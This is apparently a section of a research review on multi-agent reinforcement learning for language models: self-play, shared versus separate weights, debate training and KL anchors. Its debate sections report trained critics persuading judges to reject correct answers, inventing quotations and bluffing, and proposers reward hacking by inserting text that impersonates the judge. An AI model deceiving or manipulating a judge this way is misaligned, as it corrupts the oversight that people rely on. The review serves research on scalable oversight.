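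Models with more prior training gained much less than the base models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's outputs rose from 60.4% to 61.8%. Part of the base models' gain may therefore have come from bringing out skills they already had, which other kinds of training would also do.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the copy with a fixed opponent from another company, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The learner won none of its games against it at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384, but its benchmark scores improved less than with self-play. They conclude that it learned to exploit a static opponent. The benchmark scores are the main evidence for this, since a player that improved more generally would also win more games. The result is evidence against training with a frozen opponent, but it doesn't show whether a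 separate opponent that also learns would be worse than a copy, because SPIRAL's main experiments have no condition in which two separate policies both keep learning.

SPIRAL also offers evidence on how skill passes through shared weights. Liu and colleagues trained one specialist for each of three games and one generalist on all three, then tested them against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Across six types of game, the generalist won 59.5% of its games and the best specialist won 52.9%. But a developer with all three specialists would use each one for its own game. Used that way, the specialists won 48.1% on the three training games, compared with 47.1% for the generalist.

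The specialists did about as well as the generalist but used three times as many updates in total. The poker specialist scored lower than the generalist at poker, 48.5% to 53.9%, so practice at the other two games apparently helped. The generalist also beat every specialist on three games that none of the models had trained on. Skill seems to transfer between tasks through shared weights, though the generalist did slightly worse than the specialist at tic-tac-toe and worse by a larger margin at negotiation.

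In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model plays both self-play roles, inventing coding tasks and solving them. As *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the system, software checks each proposed task and computes the correct answer, and the model earns rewards for the quality of its tasks and the accuracy of its solutions. It trains on both roles at once, using a method of calculating advantages designed for several tasks. Sharing one model between the roles is appealing here because understanding why a problem is hard also helps in solving it.

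SPAG (2024) is an earlier example of the shared design. One model played both sides of Adversarial Taboo, a game where one player tries to make the other say a secret word. Liu and colleagues note that SPAG learned only from batches of finished games, while SPIRAL keeps generating new games with its latest policy.

### What separate copies can learn

*Dr. Zero* (2026) uses two copies of one base model, as R-Zero does. One copy, the proposer, writes questions that require a search engine and varies how many search steps they need. The other, the solver, tries to answer them. Training alternates between the two. The proposer gets a higher reward for questions that are challenging but still answerable, so once the solver can easily answer simple questions, the proposer has to write harder ones to keep its reward high. This pushes the proposer to differ from the solver throughout training.

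Absolute Zero shows that the same progression can happen with one set of weights. With separate weights, learning to write difficult questions can't directly damage the ability to answer them, but improvement in one role doesn't directly help the other, and the two copies can improve at different rates. If the solver stops improving, training soon puts little pressure on the proposer to change either.

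ACC-Debate (2024) is an early system that trained separate models to work together in a debate. An actor answers the question, a critic comments on the answer, and the actor revises it. The two roles share a goal, so the critic succeeds when the actor's final answer is right.

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives agents separate weights even though they all have the same role. Each agent has its own small adapter on a compressed base model and its own KL penalty. The agents debate over several turns in the format of Du and colleagues. Park and colleagues trained a verifier to estimate whether an answer is correct, and it scores each reply. An agent's reward includes the scores of later replies by all the agents, so a comment that helps the others can raise the agent's own reward.

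Park and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned to collaborate or had just become better at the subject. On GSM8K questions without discussion, two trained adapters scored 60.4% and 61.1%, close to the original model's 60.9%, so training had not made the agents better at answering alone. But when agents discussed GSM8K problems over three turns, those trained on a language task improved from 67.7% to 72.0%, while untrained agents fell from 67.7% to 64.0%.

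Imitation did not produce the same skill. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,280 of its best discussions, accuracy after the third turn was 11.4 points lower than without training. Agents may need to see what happens when they follow bad advice, and a dataset of only successful discussions contains few examples of that.

MAPoRL also trained pairs with different base models, combining Phi-3 with either Qwen2.5 or Llama 3, and found that these pairs did better than the same pairs without training. This shows that different models can learn to work together, but not that they learn more than copies of one model would. The paper's main comparisons are between trained and untrained agents, or between reinforcement learning and imitation, so they don't show what would have happened if all the agents had shared one adapter.

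Park and colleagues argue for training the agents at the same time. They describe a two-turn game in which a player can either contribute a partial idea or answer alone. A partial idea is less likely to earn an immediate reward, but if both players contribute one in the first turn, they solve the problem in the second. Suppose a partial idea earns 0.3, an answer given alone 0.5 and a joint solution 1. If both players contribute, each earns 1.3 over the two turns. If only one contributes, that player earns 0.8, while a player who answers alone in both turns earns 1.0.

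If the partner contributes 30% of the time, a player who also contributes earns 0.95 on average (0.3 × 1.3 + 0.7 × 0.8), so it does better working alone. Contributing is worthwhile only if the partner does so at least 40% of the time. A learner paired with an uncooperative frozen model will therefore learn not to cooperate. If both players learn, they can learn to cooperate, depending on where they start and on the exact rewards. A single model playing both sides could also learn to cooperate, since each improvement in its behaviour also improves its partner.

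### How much can sharing cost?

In theory, players that share weights can lose almost all of the reward they could earn with separate weights. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which players with a common reward have to choose different actions.

In the two-player version, each player chooses 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. Both earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. With separate policies, one player can always choose 0 and the other always 1, so they earn 1 every time. Now suppose they must share a policy that chooses 0 with probability θ. Their choices differ in two ways, each with probability θ(1 − θ), so the expected reward is

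2θ(1 − θ)

This is largest at θ = ½, where it equals ½, so the players do best by tossing coins and still lose half of the possible reward.

The loss from sharing a policy grows quickly with the number of players. For an even number n, the players earn 1 only if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse. A shared policy earns at most 2/2ⁿ, which is an eighth of the best possible reward for four players and about 0.2% for ten.

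The proof gives the shared policy no information about which player it is, but a language model normally gets this information in its prompt. If the prompt says "you are player 1" or "you are player 2", one set of weights can learn to choose 0 as player 1 and 1 as player 2, and the loss disappears. If each player chooses its assigned number only 90% of the time, the players earn 0.82 on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The example therefore shows a risk for shared policies that ignore their role, but it doesn't show that a language model with clear role prompts has to lose anything.

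Kuba and colleagues also compared shared and separate weights on two simulated robots whose joints are divided among several agents. Sharing weights led to worse final performance, and the gap was larger with six agents than with two. This fits the theory, but controlling a robot's joints is very different from playing two roles in a conversation.

The same paper also shows a danger in giving players separate weights. Suppose two players each choose a number at random around their own average, and both earn the product of the two numbers. Their averages are −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.06. The first player can improve this by raising its average, and the second by lowering its own, as long as the other doesn't move. A limit on how far a policy may move in one update allows each average to change by 1. If both players move that far at once, the averages become 0.75 and −0.75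 and the expected reward falls to −0.56, although either move alone would have raised it.

Kuba and colleagues avoid this by updating the players one after another. The first player moves its average to 0.75. The second player now does better by raising its own average, so it moves to 1.25, which brings the expected reward to 0.94. A shared average also avoids the clash, because both players always move in the same direction. Separate players may therefore need more careful updates to benefit from being separate.

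### From two players to a population

Players can cycle through the same strategies whether they share weights or have separate ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that trains only against an opponent that always plays rock learns to play paper. The opponent then learns scissors, and the player learns rock in response. Each new strategy beats the one before it, but the third is rock again, where the cycle began. A single model that trains against the latest version of itself can cycle in the same way.

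A high win rate against the previous version is therefore weak evidence of progress. SPIRAL's player won between 50.9% and 52.3% of its games against the version from 16 updates earlier. Such even games are useful for training, but a player could have a similar win rate against a recent version and still lose to a much older one. The benchmark gains are better evidence that SPIRAL's players were improving.

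Keeping old opponents in the pool can break the cycle. If a rock-paper-scissors player faces equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players, no single choice wins more often than it loses. A player that always plays paper soon meets an opponent that beats it with scissors. The best strategies across the whole pool are those that no opponent can exploit.

DeepMind built its 2019 StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, around such a pool. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe it in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. All the players in the league began as models that imitated human games, and they then had different jobs:

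- Main agents played against themselves and against past players, with more games against the opponents they found hardest. These were the agents DeepMind wanted to make strong.
- Main exploiters played against the current main agents and looked for weaknesses. An exploiter didn't have to be good against anyone else.
- League exploiters looked for strategies that would beat the league as a whole.

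From time to time, the trainer added a frozen copy of each player to the league. It then reset the main exploiter, and sometimes the league exploiters, to the model that imitated humans. A player that has long practiced one narrow attack is a poor starting point for finding another. Resetting it restored the wide range of strategies in human play, and the main agents still had to defend against the old attack because the frozen copy stayed in the league.

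The ablations supported this division of labour. Adding exploiters to a league of main agents made the main agents stronger and the league harder to exploit. Agents trained by plain self-play were nearly as strong on average but more forgetful, meaning that some of their own earlier versions could beat them more easily. The players' different goals and the memory of past opponents both contributed, so the result isn't evidence that separate weights are enough by themselves.

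Language-model training has mostly not adopted this structure. In SPIRAL, *Stronger-MAS* and MAPoRL, the players learn from games with their current partners. Foundation Model Self-Play (2025) comes closer to a population, but as Liu and colleagues describe it, its language models write and improve programs that play the games instead of playing the games directly.

Storage is no longer a strong reason to avoid a league. Park and colleagues report that each of their adapters has less than 0.2% as many parameters as the base model, so a hundred frozen opponents would add less than a fifth to the model's size. The compute needed to generate the games is a bigger burden. A league has to train exploiters that the developer will never deploy, and to play many games against old opponents that the main player already usually beats.

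## What has happened when debaters were trained in different roles?

Proposers trained through debate have been more accurate than single models trained directly against the same judge, though the gain was only about two percentage points in the largest experiment. Critics have been harder to train well because they earn rewards when the judge rejects an answer. They learned to attack correct answers as well as wrong ones, and some judges believed them.

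In most of the games in the previous section, the rules or an answer key determined who won. In debate training, a judge decides and can be mistaken, so a player can win by being convincing even when it is wrong.

### Two copies on opposite sides

In the debates about short stories described earlier, Arnesen and colleagues trained a single adapter for both sides, so the two copies differed only in which answer they had to defend. They first fine-tuned the model on transcripts of debates between people and between GPT-4 models, then ran two rounds of preference training on its own speeches. They kept the judge's weights fixed while the debaters trained. In a tournament between checkpoints, the model's win rate rose from 31% before preference training to 67% afterward.

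To find out why debate helped the judge, the researchers varied what the judge could read. The figures are averages over all checkpoints.

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One consultant arguing for one answer | 68 |
| A consultant for each answer, in separate sessions, with the judge's scores averaged | 72 |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75 |
| A debate | 77 |

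The judge was nine points more accurate with a debate than with one consultant. Seven of those points came from seeing arguments for both answers. At most two came from debaters answering each other, and part of that may reflect the different training of debaters and consultants. The judge was just as accurate on one-round debates, where neither side could reply, as on longer ones.

Training with an opponent seemed to change what the players learned. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start, while consultants quoted fewer. The debaters' win rates under the training judge also had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under an untrained GPT-4o judge. For consultants, the correlation was 0.51, which suggests they had learned arguments that worked mainly on the judge they trained against.

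### A critic that learned to condemn everything

Arnesen and colleagues assigned the debaters their answers, so testing whether debate improves a model's own answers required a game in which one player proposes an answer. The 2026 run with Qwen3 debaters used such a game, after the debaters had kept proposing the same solution in a symmetric format. One Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters played both proposer and critic, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B judged the proposals. The questions came from the two hardest levels of the MATH dataset. The judge decided after one critique or, in a longer format, after the proposer had replied and the critic had responded again.

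As baselines, the researchers also trained the proposer alone, using rewards from either the judge, with no critic, or an answer key. Proposer accuracy rose in every run, and both debate formats ended up between the two baselines. When a second Qwen3 model replaced the weak judge, the methods' results were hard to distinguish. That judge could recognise correct proposals almost perfectly at the start, so there was little room for a critic to help.

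In the longer format, the critic learned to condemn proposals in harsh, emotive language whether or not they were wrong. It would even agree at first that a proposal looked correct, then call it wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 updates, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The same happened to the stronger judge, but more slowly.

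Proposer accuracy kept rising anyway. This can happen because the trainer compares each proposal with other proposals for the same question, so the proposer learns from how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones. The next table gives an invented example in which 70% of proposals are right.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Judge accuracy |
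|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild critic | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 75% |
| Harsh critic | 35% | 5% | 30 points | 53% |

The harsh critic makes the judge much less accurate, but right answers keep the same advantage over wrong ones. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, that advantage would fall to zero and the proposer would learn nothing.

The run used a single random seed, and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the judge-only baseline, so they regard the improvement as an early sign that the training can work. They are more confident that the critic behaved as it did because, under the rules, it earned a reward for every rejection and spoke last.

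### Keeping the critic in check

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment at Google DeepMind and limited how much the critic could write. They used harder problems because they believed the Qwen3 model had nearly mastered MATH before training and could improve only because its reasoning was kept short.

As before, a single model played both roles, this time one in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and its weights stayed fixed. The judge gave eight verdicts on each debate, and each debater's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. If six favoured the proposer, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Roughly half of each batch trained the model as a proposer and half as a critic. The critic lost some of its reward if it went over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words,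 depending on the run.

| How the proposer trained | Peak accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Alone, with rewards from the judge | 72.6 |
| Against a critic, with rewards from the judge | 74.7 |
| Alone, with rewards from an answer key | 77.3 |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The figures combine four debate runs and three runs without a critic, but use only one run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics overstate the certainty of the result by treating several answers to one question as independent.

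The difference grew after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost every answer, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This matters for tasks with no answer key, where a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

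The word limit was essential because, in preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a shorter account with the same title, reports that proposer accuracy then collapsed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, who wrote it, say the critic has an advantage because it moves second and can adapt its attack to a finished answer. They accept a one-sided critic in principle, because they keep only the proposer's first answer after training, and they compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case whatever the facts. But a 150-word limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

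The order of play seems to matter too, and an extra turn may help or hurt depending on who gets it. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The critic then began to invent quotations and bluff. Giving the proposer a final reply kept the judge accurate for longer, and proposer accuracy nearly matched that of runs with the ordinary judge and no reply. In the Qwen3 run, the critic got the last of the extra turns and used it to reverse itself.

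Kenton and colleagues also looked for the cycles that Irving and colleagues had worried about. They paired proposers with critics from slightly earlier or later in training and saw no clear cycle. The critic seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and the proposer after about 40%. However, pairing only nearby checkpoints could miss a slow cycle.

### Prompted differences under training

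The same experiments tested whether a difference created by a prompt survives training. One critic was prompted to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and another to make the strongest case against the proposer. Both ended up behaving the same way. They often conceded early in training but rarely did late in training, when they alternated between pointing out real gaps and quibbling over the wording of the problem.

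Kenton and colleagues also told some proposers to give wrong answers. Wrong answers lowered their reward, so those proposers learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge, however, kept inventing errors throughout training, because the judge accepted them and the critic was rewarded.

### Separate players that barely learned

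Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, gave each player its own weights but got almost no learning from either. They started with two copies of Llama 3.2 1B and trained them in prover-estimator debate, a format designed for arguments that hide a flaw in a step too difficult to check. It works like this:

1. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each one a probability of being true.
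3. The prover picks the claim where it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and the two players repeat the process on that claim.
4. When they reach a claim that is simple enough, a larger language model checks it.

The estimator learned from its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). The prover learned through GRPO, with rewards for exposing the estimator's mistakes and reaching correct answers, and a KL penalty for diverging from the base model. The estimator trained in every iteration and the prover only in every fifth, so the prover had at most 20 rounds of updates in 100 iterations.

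The prover's KL divergence from the base model stayed almost flat, and its average reward was mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear trend. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter version, the smaller claims were mostly unrelated to the original claim, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 0.5. A guess of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether the claim is true or false, so an estimator can avoid large penalties without learning to distinguish the two.

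Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward honesty at equilibrium without gradient-based training ever reaching that equilibrium. They also report that the players settled into exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or into uninformative play, but the prover hardly changed from its base model, so it can't have learned much of a strategy. The experiment's small scale could explain the failure just as well. A model with one billion parameters had to reason about stories several thousand words long, with noisy feedback and few updates. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, but the 8B model completed only 120 iterations in four days. The experiment shows how hard it is to get such a game started, but not whether separate weights help players that can already do the task.

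### Does the critic have to learn?

A developer could train the proposer against a critic that never changes. The critic then couldn't learn tricks, but the proposer might learn to avoid whatever the critic looks for.

Arcadia Alignment, the research group behind the ten-question programming test described earlier, found no clear benefit from a stronger critic across 28 questions on programming, formal proofs and abstract visual puzzles. The researchers did not change any model's weights. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker open model scored every pair. To simulate a stronger critic, the researchers drew ten critiques at random and kept the one that lowered the solution's score most.

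This method, called best-of-n, has an exact formula. If N critiques are ranked from least to most damaging and the critic makes n draws with replacement, it keeps the critique with rank r with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The most damaging of 50 critiques has a 2% chance of being kept with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. Researchers strengthen the proposer in the same way, by drawing several solutions and keeping the one that scores best after the critic's attack. They can therefore vary each player's strength separately using the same set of texts.

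Adding an ordinary critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate than relying on the judge alone. Strengthening that critic made essentially no further difference on any of the three kinds of question. Arcadia Alignment doesn't rule out a small benefit, because stronger selection relies on fewer critiques and makes the estimates noisier. The critics also had to write without reasoning first. They often announced several faults and withdrew them before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to doubt them.

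In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained both players for many rounds and reached the opposite conclusion. A generator writes a biography or a program, and a critic with separate weights names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false fact or a test the program would fail. An outside validator then checks that point, using Wikipedia for biographies. The critic wins only if the fault is real. The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies written by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

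| | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9 |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5 |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7 |

Training the generator against the fixed critic produced a slightly higher share of correct facts. Wu and colleagues still prefer the trained critic, because the generator facing the fixed one avoided errors partly by including fewer facts, and ended up with fewer correct facts than before training. The better choice depends on whether the reader wants a fuller biography or a more accurate one. Most of the improvement in accuracy happened without training the critic.

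In programming, the trained critic helped only slightly more than the fixed one. On HumanEval's 164 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 91.5% to 92.1% with a fixed critic and to 93.3% with a trained one, which is two more problems solved than with the fixed critic. The rate at which each critic's tests exposed real errors is better evidence. The fixed critic's rate fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the generator adapted to its tests, while the trained critic's rate stayed above 39%.

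Kenton and colleagues also tried fixed critics in preliminary runs and found them no better than no critic. They conclude that the two players have to train together. But their fixed critics were models accessed through an API, and may have differed from the trained critic in other ways besides being fixed.

### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the experiments is probably how they check critiques. Training the critic helps the proposer if it makes wrong answers more likely to lose relative to right ones. Suppose training the critic gets wrong answers rejected 15 percentage points more often. If a validator blocks invented faults, the advantage of right answers over wrong ones grows by 15 points. But if the critic also becomes more forceful and the judge therefore rejects right answers 15 points more often, the proposer's learning signal doesn't improve, even though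 the critic wins more often.

RLAC depends on the validator's check. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts ended at 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%. A word limit is a cruder protection, since the critic can still invent faults but has less space to make them convincing.

The experiments also differed in how much the proposer could adapt to the critic. In Arcadia Alignment's test, the proposer chose among at most 20 answers to each question and couldn't apply what worked on one question to the next, so it couldn't learn a fixed critic's habits. The RLAC generator had many rounds in which to learn them. By round 16, about 81% of the facts that the fixed critic flagged as suspicious were correct, compared with about 60% for the trained critic. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic might start to help once the proposer begins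 to overfit to the ordinary one.

The critics also started with different abilities. Sonnet 4.6 could already find many faults when prompted, whereas the small Qwen3 critics in RLAC first had to learn how. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of correct facts fell from 65.3% to 64.1% early in training, then later reached 88.9%. Wu and colleagues attribute the early drop to a critic that was still naming trivial or imaginary mistakes. A fixed critic may be enough for a capable model and a short run, but a long run gives the proposer time to learn which mistakes the critic misses.

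### A critic that knows more than the judge

Elasky (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offers a test that developers can run before training any models. On code and logic problems, debate led to better verdicts than consultancy in three of five pairings of debaters with a weaker judge. It helped when two conditions held. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right proposals from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

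In the two pairings where debate had no effect, the critic was about as good as the judge at classifying answers. The judges also checked far less of the reasoning after a critique. Replies after the first critique made no measurable difference in any pairing, which fits what Arnesen and colleagues found with one-round debates.

Suppose a judge alone can tell right proposals from wrong ones 70% of the time. With a critic who is right 85% of the time, the judge can reach 85% just by always adopting the critic's opinion. If the critic is also right only 70% of the time, this doesn't help, and the judge can improve only by working out who is right when the two disagree.

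However, the critics in this study were free to agree with the proposer. In a zero-sum game, a critic gains nothing by agreeing, and Kenton and colleagues found that their critics almost stopped doing so. If a critic objects to every proposal, the judge can't tell from an objection alone whether a proposal is right. If 75% of proposals are right, such a critic is wrong 75% of the time, however well it could classify them if asked. The judge therefore has to check the content of the objections.

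Kenton and colleagues have some direct evidence of this problem. They froze the proposer and used the true answers to reward the critic for classifying solutions correctly. The critic learned to do this reasonably well, but it had trouble passing that skill on to the judge. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too noisy or too reluctant to change its mind.

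Improving the judge might therefore do more than improving the critic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) treats judge exploitation as an open problem and tests whether panels of judges, including panels of different models, reduce it. Using two differently trained critics would not remove the problem if one persuadable judge decided every debate.

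### What role, skill and training contribute

In all the experiments that changed weights, the players began as copies of one model, and the judge or validator stayed fixed.

| Experiment | Weights | Players that learned | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Shared | Both sides | The initial policy |
| Qwen3 run | Shared | Both roles | None described |
| Kenton and colleagues | Shared | Both roles | None described |
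| Guan and Hou | Separate | Both players | The base model for the prover, none for the estimator |
| Wu and colleagues | Separate | Both, or only the generator | Each player's own recent policy, replaced every round |

The evidence is strongest for giving debaters different roles. Adding a critic with the same weights as the proposer raised peak accuracy and prevented the later decline. But these experiments compared training with a critic to training with no opponent. Nobody has trained models in symmetric debate on the same questions with the same judge, so some of the benefit may come from having an opponent, whatever its role.

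The evidence for a difference in skill comes from debates without training and concerns the gap between critic and judge. Players that share weights are equally knowledgeable, and as they learn, their lead over a fixed judge can grow. That makes Elasky's first condition easier to meet and the second harder, because the judge has to check claims from an increasingly superior critic.

Training the critic is most clearly worthwhile when something outside the debate can verify its claims and the proposer trains long enough to exploit a critic that stays fixed. When the only check is a judge that can be persuaded, training can teach the critic to find errors or to invent them, and both happened in the experiments.

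Debate between models with separate weights remains almost untested. Guan and Hou's players barely learned, and Wu and colleagues did not compare their design with a single model playing both roles. None of these experiments started a proposer and a critic from different fine-tunes of the same base model.

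## How does a separate KL anchor for each player work?

If a developer started a proposer and a critic from different fine-tunes of one base model, the KL penalty would strongly affect how long they stayed different. With enough training, anchoring both players to the shared base undoes the fine-tuning, while anchoring each player to its own starting policy preserves part of the difference throughout training. How much of that difference shows in the players' answers depends on how strongly the reward favours one answer over another.

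Most of the theory comes from research on board games. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL, a method for choosing moves that are strong but resemble human play. The paper applied it to Diplomacy, a seven-player game in which players need each other's cooperation, so a clever move can fail if nobody else expects it. piKL plans moves without changing any weights, but its players maximise the same kind of objective as a language model trained with a KL penalty.

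### The best response to fixed opponents

In piKL, player i maximises

reward − λᵢ × KL(πᵢ‖τᵢ)

where πᵢ is the player's policy, τᵢ is its anchor and λᵢ is the strength of the penalty. A player with λ = 0 ignores its anchor, and a player with a very large λ imitates it. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) uses the same objective for any number of players and gives each one its own reference policy, but a single strength applies to them all.

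Suppose the opponents' policies stay fixed, and let Q(a) be the average reward for answer a against them. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(a)/τ(a)) over the player's own answers, so the player maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

The best policy is

π\*(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is the sum of τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange:

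Q(a) = λ log(π\*(a)/τ(a)) + λ log Z

Putting this into the objective in place of Q(a) leaves

λ log Z − λ KL(π‖π\*)

The player can't change λ log Z. The KL term is zero if π equals π\* and lowers the total otherwise, so π\* is the only optimal policy.

The player multiplies its anchor's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. An answer with zero probability under the anchor stays at zero, whatever its reward. For a language model, each answer is a complete output, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

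### Two players with opposite anchors

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 24, and two players only ever answer 24 or 18. Answering 24 earns a reward of 1, and answering 18 earns 0. Player A's anchor answers 24 with probability 0.7, and player B's with probability 0.3.

A's anchor gives odds of 7 to 3 for the answer 24, and the formula multiplies them by exp(1/λ). At λ = 1 that factor is 2.72, so A's odds rise from 2.33 to 6.34, a probability of 0.864. B's odds rise from 0.43 to 1.16, a probability of 0.538.

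| | A answers 24 | B answers 24 | Gap in probability | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 1.69 |
| λ = 1 | 0.864 | 0.538 | 0.326 | 1.69 |
| λ = 0.25 | 0.992 | 0.959 | 0.033 | 1.69 |

A's log-odds of answering 24 are log(7/3) + 1/λ, and B's are log(3/7) + 1/λ. The reward term, 1/λ, is the same for both, so the difference is log(49/9), or 1.69, at any anchor strength, and A's odds are always 5.4 times B's. But when both players are nearly certain, even a large ratio of odds makes little difference to what they say. At λ = 0.25, A's odds are 127 to 1 and B's are 23 to 1, so both almost always answer 24.

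Separate anchors therefore protect differences between players best when different behaviors earn the same reward. If a problem can be solved by algebra or by a diagram and both methods earn the same, the factor is the same for both. A player whose anchor uses algebra 70% of the time will keep doing so at any λ.

A slight difference between two fine-tunes can also grow into a large one if it concerns something that the reward favours and both anchors rarely do. Suppose A's anchor uses a method 5% of the time and B's anchor uses it 1% of the time. If the method gets 1 more unit of reward than the alternative, then at λ = 0.25 A ends up using it 74% of the time and B 36%.

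For debate, the relevant measure is how often exactly one player is right. The next table compares A and B with two copies that share a 50/50 anchor.

| | A and B disagree | Copies disagree | Average accuracy of A and B | Accuracy of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 58% | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| λ = 1 | 47% | 39% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| λ = 0.25 | 4.8% | 3.5% | 97.6% | 98.2% |

At λ = 1, the separate anchors produce more disagreement but lower accuracy, because B's anchor lowers B's accuracy more than A's anchor raises A's. With a judge choosing between the two players' answers, A and B would beat the copies only if the judge picked the right side in at least 88% of disputes. This calculation covers only the chosen answers, and the extra disagreement might still be useful if the players learned from it.

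### What happens to a difference in starting weights?

The best policy depends on the anchor, the reward and the strength of the penalty, but not on the policy training started from. Two players with the same anchor, reward and penalty strength therefore have the same best policy, even if the developer fine-tuned them differently beforehand.

Suppose fine-tuning has taught a player to answer 24 with probability 0.7, but its anchor is the base model, which gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The player starts at a distance of

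0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.5) = 0.082 nats

from its anchor. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.) If both answers earn the same, the player can only improve its score by returning to 50/50. If 24 earns 1 more, then at λ = 1 the player ends up at 0.731, and so does a player whose fine-tuning had left it at 0.3.

A developer could anchor the players to the base model by accident. If a trainer stores the fine-tuning in an adapter, it can save memory by switching the adapter off to calculate the reference probabilities. The reference is then the base model without the fine-tuning, so the KL penalty works against the fine-tuning from the first update. To anchor each player to its own starting point, the trainer has to keep a frozen copy of each starting adapter.

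A simple model of training gives an idea of how quickly the difference fades. Assume that each update changes a player's log-odds by

η × (reward difference − λ × distance from the anchor in log-odds)

where η is the step size. If two players share an anchor, a reward and a strength, the gap between their log-odds shrinks by a fraction ηλ in every update. With η = 0.1 and λ = 1, only 35% of the gap remains after ten updates. With λ = 0.02, 82% of it is still there after a hundred. If each player has its own anchor, the gap moves at the same speed towards the gap between the anchors.

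Without a KL penalty, the log-odds gap between the players never closes in this model. They still come to behave alike where the reward favours one answer, because both choose it with probability approaching 1, but their existing differences in behaviour remain where the reward favours none.

The Qwen3 debate researchers discuss a similar idea. They distinguish choices that set where training starts, such as the initial weights and the debaters' prompts, from choices that shape how it develops, such as turn order and the judge's criteria. They suspect that the effect of the starting point may disappear as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, but they also think it could determine which of several outcomes training reaches, especially in small experiments.

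A shared anchor is one reason to expect the players' initial differences to fade during training. Anchoring each player to its own starting policy prevents this, because that policy is then part of the player's objective at every update rather than only the point where training begins.

Real players may keep differences that they should lose according to the formula, for several reasons. Training can stop long before the players reach their best policies, as in the example with λ = 0.02. Exploration also matters, because a player learns only from answers it produces. If a player has a one-in-a-million chance of trying some method in each answer, it has about a 5% chance of trying it at all in 50,000 answers. The best policy might use that method almost all the time, but the player would probably never learn that it works. A player whose fine-tuning made the method more common could discover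 it early.

The calculation also treats the policy as a table of probabilities that training can adjust one by one. But a neural network's weights affect many answers at once, and gradient updates can lead to different policies from different starting points.

### Four choices of anchor

A trainer has four main options for each player's anchor: the shared base, the player's own starting policy, a copy of the player that the trainer keeps refreshing, or none. Suppose A initially gives one answer 70% of the time and B gives it 30%. The table shows how often each would give that answer after exact training at λ = 1.

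| Anchor | If both answers earn the same | If that answer earns 1 more |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 50/50 base | Both go to 50% | Both go to 73.1% |
| Each player's own start | A stays at 70%, B at 30% | A goes to 86.4%, B to 53.8% |
| Refreshed copy of the player | A stays at 70%, B at 30% | Both approach 100% |
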